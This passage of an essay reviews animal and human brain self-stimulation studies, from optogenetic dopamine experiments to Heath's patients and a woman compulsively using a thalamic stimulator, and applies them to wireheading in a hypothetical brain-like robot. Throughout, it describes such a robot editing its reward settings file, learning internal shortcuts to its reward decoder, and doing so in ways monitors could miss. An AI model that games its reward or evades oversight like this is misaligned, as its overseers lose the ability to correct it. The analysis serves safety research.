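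Six rats received stimulation at 20 Hz and five at 50 Hz. Each rat learned that one sound came before stimulation and another before a sugar pellet. It then learned that one lever produced stimulation and another produced pellets. The researchers gradually raised the number of presses required for either reward from one to an average of ten. The 20 Hz rats pressed for stimulation when every press produced it, but their pressing declined as the requirement rose, even though they kept working for pellets. The 50 Hz rats worked about as hard for stimulation as for food.

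In the final test, the researchers played the sounds while neither lever delivered a reward. The pellet sound made rats in both groups press the pellet lever more. The stimulation sound made the 50 Hz rats press the stimulation lever in particular, but had no such effect on the 20 Hz rats. The 50 Hz rats had apparently learned to expect stimulation as a specific reward, which differed from food as much as one food differs from another.

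That result fits poorly with Shizgal's theory of self-stimulation. He proposes that the electrode's current reaches the brain's systems for judging how good a reward is and when it will come, but not the perceptual system that identifies it. A rat would then know that the lever gives it something valuable without knowing what. But Shizgal's theory is about electrodes, which excite whatever fibers run past the tip, while Millard and colleagues stimulated only dopamine neurons.

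The 20 Hz stimulation was strong enough to produce learning. In a blocking experiment with nine other rats, the researchers first paired two lights with two kinds of pellet, then added a new sound to each light. Rats normally wouldn't learn about the sounds, because the lights already predicted the pellets. But for one of the sounds, the researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons at 20 Hz as the pellet arrived. When they later played the sounds alone, the rats spent more time at the food port during that sound than during the other. After some of the rats learned to associate that sound's pellet with illness, they responded less to the sound, so the stimulation had helped them link the sound to that particular food. The difference between the two sounds was only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test, but the researchers reproduced it in the rats from the lever experiment.

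In the robot, a positive prediction error always raises the value estimate. It isn't obvious how such a system could have a signal that teaches an association without becoming worth much effort. If dopamine can work this way in a rat, then not every teaching signal in a brain is a target for wireheading. But it would be a mistake to expect the same of a hybrid that learns as the robot does. The groups were also small, with five and six rats, and the same rats poked their noses into a hole at a very high rate when each poke produced the 20 Hz stimulation, so it had some appeal.

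### Fat or stimulation?

In the starvation experiments, rats chose between stimulation and food they badly needed. Pascoli and colleagues gave mice a less urgent choice, since the animals could eat freely between sessions. One lever delivered a drop of tasty fat solution, and the other delivered light to their dopamine neurons in two bursts of five pulses at 20 Hz. A sensor tracked dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain area that receives a lot of it.

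Of 68 mice, 27 (39.7%) preferred the fat, 28 (41.2%) were undecided and 13 (19.1%) preferred stimulation. These preferences were stable. Directly stimulating the dopamine neurons, at least at this strength, was therefore not enough to make most of the mice prefer it to the fat.

The stimulation released about as much dopamine in the mice that disliked it as in the mice that preferred it. But mice that preferred stimulation released more dopamine at the cue that announced it, and mice that preferred fat released more at the fat cue. The difference in dopamine between the two cues had a correlation of 0.55 with a mouse's later choices, while the dopamine released on delivery didn't predict them. The mice were nearly genetically identical and the sexes differed only weakly, so neither genes nor sex explains much of the variation. Two copies of a cortical model with slightly different histories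 might likewise respond differently to the same shortcut, so testing only one could mislead a laboratory.

Many more mice preferred stimulation when it lasted longer. The team gave 27 of the mice 30 bursts per press instead of two. Six still preferred the fat, 14 switched to stimulation, and 7 had preferred stimulation all along. The average dopamine response to the stimulation cue had been smaller than the response to the fat cue, and it grew to about four times as large. Mice also differed in whether they preferred cocaine or fat. At the higher of two doses, 27 of 49 preferred cocaine and 22 preferred fat. At the lower dose, 15 of 25 preferred fat and 10 were undecided.

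The long stimulation still used pulses at 20 Hz, and mice kept stimulating themselves at the same rate when the researchers increased the number of presses required. This is hard to reconcile with the rats that gave up on 20 Hz as the requirement rose. Millard and colleagues attribute their result to how fast the neurons fire, not to the total number of pulses. The mouse result suggests that long enough stimulation can make up for a lower pulse frequency, although the species and equipment were different.

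Pascoli and colleagues also tested Redish's idea directly. As the mice learned, the dopamine burst at the delivery of fat faded, but the burst at each stimulation persisted, as the model assumes. Dopamine also dipped when a due stimulation didn't arrive, so the mice had learned to expect it. The researchers then gave 29 mice more than 500 further trials over four weeks. In the worked example above, 500 trials would have added 50 to the value of stimulation. But the dopamine response to the cue didn't grow, and preferences didn't move toward stimulation. The undecided mice shifted slightly toward fat.

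The dopamine response to a cue is only an indirect measure of estimated value, and it presumably has a ceiling. But these mice can't have been near that ceiling, because longer stimulation raised the response considerably in other mice. The cue for cocaine evoked more dopamine than the cue for fat in most animals, as Redish's model implies, but any larger reward would have the same effect. The results fit better with the idea that stimulation acts as a reward of a certain size, and that its estimated value rises to that size and then stays there.

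If that is right, the size of the shortcut's reward matters a lot, and engineers could make the shortcut less attractive by capping the reward signal at a level that ordinary good behavior can reach. The cap would help less with a planner than with a mouse. Many mice were undecided between two rewards of similar value, but a planner that picks the highest predicted total will always take the shortcut if it is even slightly better.

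### Pressing through foot shocks

Olds also measured how much pain rats would endure for stimulation. He put a pedal at each end of a box with an electrified grid in between, and let the rat press three times at one end before it had to cross to the other. Well-fed rats running for stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats running for food after a day without food. In 1958 Olds judged that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. In a later article, he wrote that the rats tolerated four times as much shock.

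Not every animal keeps choosing stimulation when it carries a risk of pain. Pascoli and colleagues took 27 mice that preferred long stimulation to fat and added a risk of a mild foot shock to the stimulation lever. Eighteen switched to the fat and nine stayed with stimulation. The light used for stimulation released as much dopamine as before in both groups. The dopamine response to the stimulation cue tended to shrink in the mice that switched, but stayed high in the nine that didn't. The researchers suggest that these nine failed to update their estimate of stimulation's value when the shock risk made it a worse option.

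In another test the mice had no fat to turn to, and every third stimulation came with a shock. Of 124 mice, 72 largely gave up and 52 carried on. How often a mouse had stimulated itself before the shocks began did not predict whether it would persist, but its choices did. Among mice that had picked punished stimulation over fat, 86% also persisted in this test. Mice that more often chose a low dose of cocaine, a weak artificial reward, were also more likely to persist through the shocks later. A laboratory might get a similar warning by offering a cortical model a small, harmless shortcut to reward before it can find a large one.

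Some of the mice that looked compulsive were less so when they had an alternative. Of the mice that kept stimulating themselves despite the shocks, 10% to 15% chose fat over punished stimulation when both were available.

A simpler explanation for persistence is that the shock bothers some mice less. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its mice also divided into those that gave up under punishment and those that persisted. Before the punishment began, both groups had worked equally hard for stimulation in a test that kept increasing the work required. But in the mice that persisted, the shock produced a weaker response in the superior colliculus, the midbrain area that helps a mouse flee from a looming shape. Suppressing this area made the mice that had given up more willing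 to endure the shocks, and activating it in the persistent mice reduced their self-stimulation. The suppression experiment is more convincing, because activating an area that can make a mouse freeze might interfere with almost any behavior.

Byrnes places the superior colliculus in the steering subsystem, so an innate alarm may help restrain an animal that has found a direct source of reward. A drive module could contain something similar, such as a large penalty for tampering with the module's settings. But a robot that could open the settings file could set that penalty to zero, whereas the mice had no lever that switched off their alarm.

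## Can a cortex learn to trigger its reward source through its own activity?

On the internal-signal route, the drive module reads the cortical model's activity, so the right activity brings reward without any movement. Several laboratories have built a similar link in animals. They record from the cortex, use a computer to detect a particular kind of activity, and stimulate the animal's reward circuits when it appears.

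### Dopamine for a pattern in motor cortex

The experiment closest to the hybrid comes from Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for a neural law of effect*. They placed electrodes in the motor cortex of mice and an optical fiber in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region with many of the brain's dopamine neurons. In ten mice, a virus had made these neurons fire in response to blue light. In six control mice, the same neurons carried only a fluorescent protein, so the light couldn't make them fire.

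For each mouse, the researchers arbitrarily picked two groups of two to four motor cortex neurons. A computer then did the following every half second:

1. It counted each neuron's spikes, adjusted the count for that neuron's usual level and range, and added up the counts within each group.
2. It gave each group a rank from 1 to 4, with cutoffs at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the group's activity before that day's training.
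3. It subtracted one group's rank from the other's. The result had seven possible values, and the computer played a different tone for each, from 5 to 19 kHz.

The mouse could therefore hear how close its neurons were to the target. The lowest tone marked the target, which required the first group's activity to be in the top tenth of its usual range while the second group's was in the bottom tenth. A second and a half after the mouse reached the target, the laser stimulated its dopamine neurons for two seconds. As a control, the reverse pattern produced the highest tone but no stimulation. If stimulation had only made the neurons more excitable or erratic, both patterns should have become more common.

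The two patterns were equally common before training. If the groups fired independently, each pattern would occur in about 1% of the half-second windows, or roughly once every 50 seconds.

Training lasted four days, with one session a day. From the second session on, the ten mice produced the rewarded pattern significantly more often than their baseline activity predicted, and the control mice never did. Five of the ten learned clearly, each significantly preferring the rewarded pattern to the reverse one in both the third and fourth sessions. The other five, as a group, produced the rewarded pattern more often but didn't come to prefer it.

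In the five clear learners, the neurons the computer read also began to vary together, increasingly along the dimension that set the tone. Other neurons recorded in the same mice did not change this way. So the stimulation gradually reorganized the activity to hit the target more directly, in addition to making a lucky pattern recur.

Motor cortex controls movement, so the mice might have learned a movement, such as twitching a paw, that produced the pattern as a side effect. Athalye and colleagues found that the stimulation hadn't reinforced any particular visible movement or any preference for a place in the box, though they concede that very subtle movements are hard to rule out. The stimulation also didn't seem to drive the recorded neurons directly. The fiber was on the opposite side of the brain from the electrodes, and stimulation had no observable effect on the neurons' average firing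 rates.

The mice learned to trigger the reward by trial and error, without knowing that they had a VTA or which few neurons the computer was reading. A reward-trained cortical model should be able to do the same, because its learning rule strengthens whatever activity came before the reward, whether that activity turned a wheel or only changed a decoder's output. A frozen predictor could not learn this way, since reward doesn't alter its weights.

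### One neuron at a time

Eberhard Fetz reported in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969) that monkeys could learn to raise the firing rate of a single cortical neuron by 50% to 500% when a high rate earned them a food pellet.

Almost half a century later, Eaton, Libey and Fetz (2016), in *Operant conditioning of neural activity in freely behaving monkeys with intracranial reinforcement*, replaced the food with current to the nucleus accumbens, the dopamine-rich forebrain area. In an initial test, their three monkeys did a wrist exercise for the current about as readily as for fruit sauce. The researchers then delivered current whenever a chosen neuron in motor cortex fired faster than a set rate. The current was available for one to three minutes at a time, with breaks of three to ten minutes.

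While the monkeys sat restrained in a booth, 48 of 58 neurons fired significantly faster when the current was available, some more than five times as fast. When a monkey moved freely around its cage with a small computer on its head, firing rose significantly in 21 of 33 sessions, but often by only 13% to 18%. Test pulses to the same sites didn't make the neurons fire, so the increases came from learning.

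This is weaker evidence for the internal-signal route than the mouse experiment. In the booth, the monkeys often pushed harder with their wrists when the neuron fired faster, so they may have triggered the current by moving. Eaton and colleagues chose neurons that were active during the wrist exercise, and they didn't track movement in the cage.

The difference between booth and cage is still informative. Most booth sessions gave the monkey a cursor that followed the neuron's firing rate, while in the cage it heard only faint clicks. Restraint also kept unrewarded firing low, which made increases easier to detect. One neuron that the researchers tested in both places had a median unrewarded rate of 13 spikes a second in the booth and 25 in the cage. Finally, the cage contained food, toys and neighbors to groom. In a standard formula for how animals divide their effort, which Eaton and colleagues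 fitted to the wrist exercise, the response rate is

R = k × r / (r + rₑ)

where r is the strength of the reward on offer, rₑ is the reward available from everything else, and k is the highest possible rate. (The full version also subtracts a threshold from r.) If k is 20 responses a minute and r is 1, raising rₑ from 0.25 to 1 cuts the rate from 16 to 10. A robot with plenty of other rewarding things to do might likewise be slower to take up an internal shortcut. The shortcut would pay just as much once the robot found it, however.

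### How quickly does learning find the cause?

An animal does many things in the seconds before a reward arrives. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly mice learn which of those actions led to the reward. The mice wandered around an open box wearing wireless motion sensors, and software sorted each animal's movements into at least 30 types. The researchers picked one type for each mouse, perhaps a particular turn of the head and body, and stimulated the mouse's VTA dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds whenever it made that movement. The stimulation released about as much dopamine as an unexpected taste of sugar.

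Behavior shifted after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first the mice made the movement that triggered stimulation more often, along with similar ones, and made very different movements less often. They also repeated things they had happened to do in the second or so before the stimulation. With further stimulations, the similar and incidental movements faded and the triggering movement came to dominate. When the researchers switched the stimulation to a quite different movement, the mice learned that one and largely dropped the first.

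Rui Costa was a senior researcher on both this experiment and the motor cortex one, so they are not independent. Tang and colleagues also reinforced movements rather than patterns of neural activity. But their mice had no lever to find and no tone to guide them, so their speed is more impressive. If a cortical model needed as few rewards to learn, and produced a rewarded pattern by chance once every 50 seconds, it would collect those 10 to 15 rewards in about 8 to 13 minutes.

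The early spread to similar movements suggests that someone monitoring a hybrid could miss the start of an internal shortcut. A robot that had begun to find one might at first just spend more time on vaguely related thoughts, such as remembering visits from its friend. This would often be harmless, so it would be hard to recognize as a warning sign.

Longer chains of movements took more time to learn. In another experiment, the mice had to make one movement and later a second to get stimulation, and they could do anything else in between. Fourteen of the 15 reached the researchers' standard, but those that naturally left a long gap between the movements learned more slowly. The mice first singled out the second movement, the one closest to the reward. Many then improved suddenly, in sessions when the typical gap between the movements fell below two to four seconds.

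Many learning algorithms behave similarly because they keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that determines how much credit each one gets. If the trace halves every second, an action one second before the reward gets half the full credit, and an action ten seconds before gets less than a thousandth. Tampering might require a robot to find a file, open it, change a number and save it, with no reward until the end. A daydream that sets off the decoder brings reward almost immediately, so it should be much easier to find by trial and error.

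### Sugar for dopamine

In the experiments so far, a computer connected the cortex to the reward circuits. It is harder to establish whether a brain can also trigger its own dopamine release without that connection.

In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) tested whether mice could learn to raise their own cortical dopamine to earn sugar water. They measured dopamine in a part of the cortex that handles touch. In untrained mice, it rose in spontaneous bursts about once every 140 seconds. They then gave nine mice a drop of sugar water whenever dopamine passed a threshold. The threshold rose slightly after each success and gradually fell when the mouse failed to reach it.

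Little changed on the first day of training. On the second, the background level of dopamine climbed, and the bursts became larger and more frequent. When the researchers withheld the sugar the next day, the increase disappeared. It returned in three mice that got another day of rewards. Three other mice received sugar at random times, and their dopamine didn't rise.

Foo and colleagues conclude that mice can control their dopamine at will and probably have some internal sense of its level. But dopamine normally rises when an animal expects a reward, so the mice may only have been expecting the sugar. The timing fits this explanation. Before training, a dopamine burst began on average 11 seconds after the mouse started licking the spout, and by the second day of training it began 5 seconds before. The mice that got random rewards don't rule this explanation out, because they couldn't tell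 when sugar was coming. A better test would reward mice for lowering their dopamine, since expecting sugar would normally raise it.

Even if the explanation is expectation rather than deliberate control, it is almost as worrying for a hybrid. If expecting sugar raises dopamine, and raised dopamine brings sugar, the expectation fulfills itself and gets stronger. A drive module that based reward partly on the cortical model's own reward forecast would create the same loop, so the robot could trigger reward just by expecting it.

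*Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that a brain's own dopamine trains it even without an external reward. The researchers filmed mice exploring a bare arena in the dark and divided their behavior into 37 common movements, most of them lasting less than half a second. As the mice switched between movements, dopamine in one part of the striatum rose and fell by about as much as it did when a mouse ate an unexpected chocolate chip. If a movement happened to coincide with a large rise, the mouse made that movement more often over the next few minutes. Using light to trigger dopamine release during a chosen movement also reinforced that movement, though the strength of the effect varied between movements and mice.

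Markowitz and colleagues write that exploring mice string movements together as if to maximize dopamine. This might be the system working properly, even though it resembles wireheading. High dopamine also made the next few seconds of behavior less predictable, which could help a mouse explore. A curiosity reward for trying new things would have a similar effect in the robot, and that would not be a malfunction.

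### Raising midbrain activity by thought

Researchers have asked people to activate their own reward circuits using fMRI neurofeedback. A volunteer watches a display of activity in one brain region and tries out thoughts that might change that activity.

MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, found that untrained volunteers who tried to motivate themselves didn't consistently activate the VTA. After training with a feedback display, volunteers could raise VTA activity without the display or any external reward, compared with both their own earlier attempts and control groups. It isn't clear that this benefited them. Duke Today (2016) reported that the team had not yet tested whether the training changed behavior.

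Later results are weaker. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) combined two studies in which a total of 59 participants imagined rewarding things while watching the signal from their dopamine midbrain. Some saw the true signal and others saw an inverted one. From before to after training, their ability to raise the signal without feedback changed by an average of 0.01 and −0.02 in the two groups with true feedback and −0.05 in the group with inverted feedback, which is no meaningful difference.

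However, individuals varied a lot. Among people given true feedback, those whose signal rose more during training also did better afterwards (a correlation of 0.62), but people given inverted feedback showed no such relationship. Hellrung and colleagues think people learn this skill by ordinary reinforcement, with each rise in the display strengthening whichever thought came before it. Some of their brain data fit that account.

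*Co-Boost*, the plan for a trial combining neurofeedback with ketamine to treat cocaine addiction, describes a similar pattern in regular cocaine users. They could raise midbrain activity with feedback, but the ability didn't carry over after a single session. Users with stronger cravings and heavier lifetime use were worse at it.

In a larger trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, Nitzan Lubianiker and colleagues randomly assigned 85 healthy adults to learn to raise activity in the reward system, to do the same in other brain regions, or to receive no neurofeedback. Everyone then received a hepatitis B vaccine. According to The Mental Elf's *Can positive expectations tune the immune system?*, both trained groups learned to raise activity in their target regions. People who raised activity more in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) also tended to produce more antibodies. The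 correlation was 0.31 among 60 participants, which means VTA activity accounted for about 10% of the variation in antibody response. The correlation for the nucleus accumbens was 0.19 and not significant.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Positive Thinking Might Boost Your Immune System's Responses to Vaccines* quotes Talma Hendler, one of the researchers, describing the effect on immunization as seemingly causal. The evidence for that is thin, because antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups. The more interesting result for wireheading is that sustained VTA activity became more closely tied to people's positive expectations as training went on. Positive expectation is also the most likely explanation for the mice that earned sugar.

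People may be able to turn the VTA down as well. Gu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, asked 20 people at risk of compulsive gaming to lower a signal on a screen. Some, chosen at random, saw a signal from their VTA, and the rest saw one from an unrelated region. Over two sessions, VTA activity fell in the first group compared with the second. The VTA's response to gaming videos also seemed to fall more in the first group. That difference was large (0.85 standard deviations), but with so few people it narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test. Cravings fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

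These people were trying to move a line on a screen because someone had asked them to, and none of the results establishes that they found the activity itself rewarding. fMRI also measures blood oxygen, not dopamine. If a thought could be nearly as rewarding as stimulation from an electrode, people would presumably discover it in childhood, without a scanner. Most people can't produce intense pleasure just by thinking, which suggests that the brain limits how strongly thoughts can drive its reward circuits, or that it discounts rewards it can produce on demand. The mice in the motor cortex experiment got around any such limit because the researchers had given them a connection that mice don't naturally have.

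### Would the robot find its decoder?

The robot's decoder for good company would be the same kind of link between cortex and reward that the researchers built into the mice. The researchers chose stimulation that they knew animals would work for, but a reward-trained model is designed to learn from its reward signal, so this difference does little to make the same result less likely in the robot.

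Feedback may be a more important difference. Foo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which animals could steer activity in their visual cortex toward a target only when they heard tones that tracked that activity. Their own mice succeeded without tones, as did those of Tang and colleagues, but neither experiment required an arbitrary pattern across chosen neurons.

Whether the robot gets the equivalent of tones depends on how the decoder gives reward. Suppose the decoder reads ten independent signals ten times a second and gives a reward only when all ten are in the top tenth of their range. By chance, this would happen about once in 10 billion readings, or once every 32 years. If the decoder instead gives a little more reward for each signal that rises, the cortical model can learn to raise one signal at a time. A graded reward is usually better for teaching the robot to seek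 company, but it makes the shortcut easier to learn for the same reason.

The robot would also have an advantage over the mouse. Athalye and colleagues picked a pattern that meant nothing to the mouse, whereas the robot would already produce the decoder's pattern every time its friend visited, and would only have to reproduce it without the friend. While the friend is in the room, the robot fully expects the reward, so imagining more company would teach it little. Alone at the charging dock, it expects no reward, so the first vivid memory of a visit would produce a large positive reward prediction error.

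On the other hand, the neurons in the mouse experiment were needed for little else during the task. In the robot, the activity that represents company also helps it decide where to go and what to say. A robot that regularly imagined a visitor might lose reward by talking to an empty room or missing a real visitor at the door. If engineers kept training the network to predict what its camera would see next, imagined visitors would also raise its prediction loss. Either penalty might keep the habit in check. But the network could learn to imagine visitors only during quiet hours at the dock, when mistakes about company would carry almost no penalty. Engineers could restrict what the drive module reads, but that would make it harder for the robot to tell warmth from politeness.

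## What happened when people could stimulate their own brains?

Unlike the rats, people who stimulated their own brains knew where the effect came from and could describe how it felt. Few people have done this, and much of the evidence comes from one laboratory with a bad record.

### Heath's patients

In 1950 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues at Tulane University in New Orleans began stimulating patients' brains through implanted electrodes. The research lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients, at first people with schizophrenia and later people with other conditions, according to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000). Heath was particularly interested in the septal region, where Olds and Milner found strong effects in rats.

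*Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963) used the rat procedure on people. Heath described two patients the same year in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, and *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (Delgado, 1969) probably discusses the same two. One had narcolepsy, which causes sudden attacks of sleep. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator that could reach several points in his brain and recorded how often he used each. He pressed most for a point in the septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if an orgasm were building, but the orgasm never came and he often felt impatient and anxious. The other patient, who had epilepsy, also pressed the septal button most.

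Heath concluded that patients will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The man with narcolepsy had an obvious reason to press the septal button, which greatly relieved his sleepiness. He may also have kept pressing it because he hoped to reach orgasm.

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, depression and a drug habit. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's counts of 1,200, 1,500 and 900 presses for the septal region on three occasions. At 1,500 presses in a three-hour session, B-19 pressed about once every seven seconds, around a tenth of the rate of Olds's rats at the best sites in the hypothalamus, though the equipment was different. He reported pleasure, alertness, goodwill and sexual arousal, and he protested each time Heath took the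 button away. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also reports euphoria, relaxation and confidence. Because Heath ended the sessions, nobody knows how long B-19 would have gone on or what he would have given up to continue.

As that paper's title indicates, Heath was trying to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual. B-19 was in police custody on a drug charge when he agreed to take part. Heath hired a prostitute and stimulated B-19's brain while he had sex with her. The New York Review of Books, drawing on Baumeister's history, reports that two of Heath's early patients died of brain abscesses after surgery and that others had seizures or infections. Heath's team also gave LSD and mescaline to patients with schizophrenia to provoke psychosis and study it.

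This history makes the patients' reports less reliable, because people in custody or on a psychiatric ward had reasons to tell Heath what he hoped to hear. Elliot Valenstein, who had earlier let a rat press a lever for 20 days, accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

Other surgeons got less dramatic results when they stimulated the septal region in patients with severe pain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes one group in which only one of six patients had satisfactory relief and another in which 12 of 19 had partial relief. In the second group, stronger current produced well-being and relaxation. A third surgeon reported flushing and nausea. Stimulating the region can evidently produce pleasant feelings, but it doesn't reliably produce euphoria.

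Few places in the human brain seem to be. Delgado summarizes results from 65 other patients, who had schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease and a total of 643 electrode contacts, mostly in the front of the brain:

| Response to stimulation | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes sleepy | 360 |
| Good mood, slight euphoria | 31 |
| Strong euphoria, laughing, wanting more | 8 |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
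| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions | about 200 |

Only about 1% of the electrode contacts produced strong euphoria and a desire for more. At the three contacts that led to complete satisfaction, patients wanted no further stimulation for a while, so people can become sated even when the brain is stimulated directly. A robot that could write to its reward signal would not have to search hundreds of sites for a good one.

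### A dial for chronic pain

The clearest human case of compulsive self-stimulation began as a treatment for pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode on the right side of her thalamus, deep in the brain, in a part that passes on touch and other sensations from the body. She had a stimulator to use when the pain was bad, with a dial for the strength of the current.

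She soon noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes the paper's account of what followed. The feeling was strongest when she left the current on at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though these bursts did not bring her to orgasm. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and continued despite several episodes of an abnormally fast heartbeat. She often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. During the last two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity.

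Portenoy and colleagues tested the patient with the current on. Her pupils widened, her stress hormones rose, and the left side of her body became weak and partly numb. Her verbal abilities got worse while her visual and spatial abilities improved. Both halves of her brain used more glucose. So many changes at once make it hard to tell whether she was stimulating herself for the erotic sensations, the pain relief or something else. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to brain stimulation. One case is enough to establish that potential, but not to show how common such addiction would be.

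Her electrode was in a sensory relay, not among the dopamine neurons that researchers usually stimulate in mice. The simplest explanation is that the current created a false sensation, which the rest of her brain valued as it would a real one. In the terms used for the robot, this is closer to the sensor route than to the tampering route. But her attempts to get past the device's maximum closely resemble tampering. Understanding where the reward came from gave her this other way to pursue it. A rat can't try this, because it doesn't know that there is a device with a maximum.

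Her requests to lose access need a different explanation. Suppose the robot had a similar dial and had to choose between an hour of using it, worth 5, and an evening with its friend five hours later, worth 10. If its discount factor is 0.8 per hour, the evening is worth 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3 now, so the robot chooses the dial. It would have made the same choice a day earlier, because 24 more hours of discounting shrink both values by the same proportion. The robot would therefore never choose to have the dial taken away.

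People often discount differently. A common formula for how they do it is

value = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. With k at 0.5 per hour, the evening is worth 10/3.5 = 2.9 when the dial is available immediately, so the dial still wins. But a day earlier, the dial is worth 5/13 = 0.38 and the evening is worth 10/15.5 = 0.65. Someone who discounts this way has a good reason to hand over the dial in advance, and will want it back when the time comes.

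If this explains the woman's behavior, a laboratory shouldn't count on a hybrid to ask for help as she did. A robot with a constant discount factor could neglect everything else for its dial without ever asking for a limit.

### Wanting and liking

The woman may also have wanted the stimulation more than she enjoyed it. In *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* (Scientific American, 2012), the neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge argue that wanting a reward and liking it depend on different brain systems, and that dopamine contributes mainly to wanting.

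Researchers measure liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape or shake their heads at bitter ones. Mice engineered to have unusually high dopamine hurried toward sweet rewards but licked their lips less than ordinary mice. Rats without dopamine made no effort to get sweets and would have starved if no one had fed them, yet they licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Electrical stimulation that raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens made rats eat more sweet food, but they wiped their mouths and shook their heads as if it tasted bad.

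Drug studies in people suggest the same thing. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, doesn't increase people's ratings of pleasure. The dopamine surge from amphetamine is related to how much people want more of the drug, but only weakly to how much they like it.

Kringelbach and Berridge apply this distinction to Heath's patients. They report finding no evidence that any patient with these electrodes found them "expressly pleasurable". In their view, B-19 simply wanted more stimulation. BBC's *The science of addiction* (2020), based on an interview with Berridge, suggests that B-19 "genuinely took no pleasure" in the feelings. It adds that Heath himself had noticed the lack of enthusiasm in B-19's descriptions.

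The patients' reports don't support such a strong claim. Heath wrote that B-19 reported feelings of pleasure, which Kringelbach and Berridge quote in the same article. Heath might have prompted that answer, but Delgado's team, working without him, heard something similar from an 11-year-old boy with epilepsy. When they stimulated one point on his left temporal lobe, he exclaimed that they could keep him there longer if they gave him these, because "I like those". He said he felt good after eight of 16 stimulations at that point, but never during 22 minutes of stimulation elsewhere.

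The boy's electrode wasn't at one of the classic reward sites, so Kringelbach and Berridge could accept his report without giving up their theory. They describe one of their own patients, an amputee who felt deep pleasure when they stimulated part of his brainstem. A German patient is more of a problem for them. He had an electrode in the nucleus accumbens, one of the regions where they doubt that stimulation produces pleasure, and at one setting he rated his happiness at ten out of ten.

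The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that people can want stimulation much more than they like it. Heath's 1963 conclusion supports this, as does the impatient man with narcolepsy. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, which restates the theory as it applies to drugs, also says that wanting grows in addiction but liking need not decline. The theory is therefore compatible with patients who enjoy the current and with those who don't, so a case like B-19's is a weak test of it.

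Wanting reward would be enough to keep the robot seeking it, because the reward signal changes the robot's connections whether or not it enjoys anything. If the robot truthfully told engineers that it didn't like looking at the nurse poster, they would still have no reason to expect it to stop.

### Asking for a higher setting

Surgeons now treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which a battery-powered device under the skin sends current to electrodes in the brain. The current usually runs continuously, and a doctor sets its strength.

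Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes the German patient, a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he came in for a new stimulator battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
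|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both scales. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man gave in but eventually stopped coming to his checkups. In a slightly different account in The New York Review of Books, the man asked for 4 volts and the doctors set 3. In both versions, he wanted more than he got but less than the maximum.

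His request was more like a planner's choice than a rat's lever pressing, because he had felt the effect of 4 volts only briefly, no longer felt it when he asked, and was choosing a setting for weeks ahead. He disliked 5 volts because it made him anxious, so his dislike doesn't show restraint. Human pleasure seems to have a peak beyond which more current makes things worse. The robot's reward signal has no peak unless engineers build one in, so a robot that can edit its settings file has no reason to stop at 10 if it can have 1,000.

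The German patient, unlike the woman with the dial, couldn't raise the current himself. Synofzik and his colleagues didn't think using stimulation to make someone happier was necessarily unethical, but they saw no good evidence that it would benefit the patient. They also wrote that doctors have no duty to raise stimulation above a therapeutic level just because a patient wants it.

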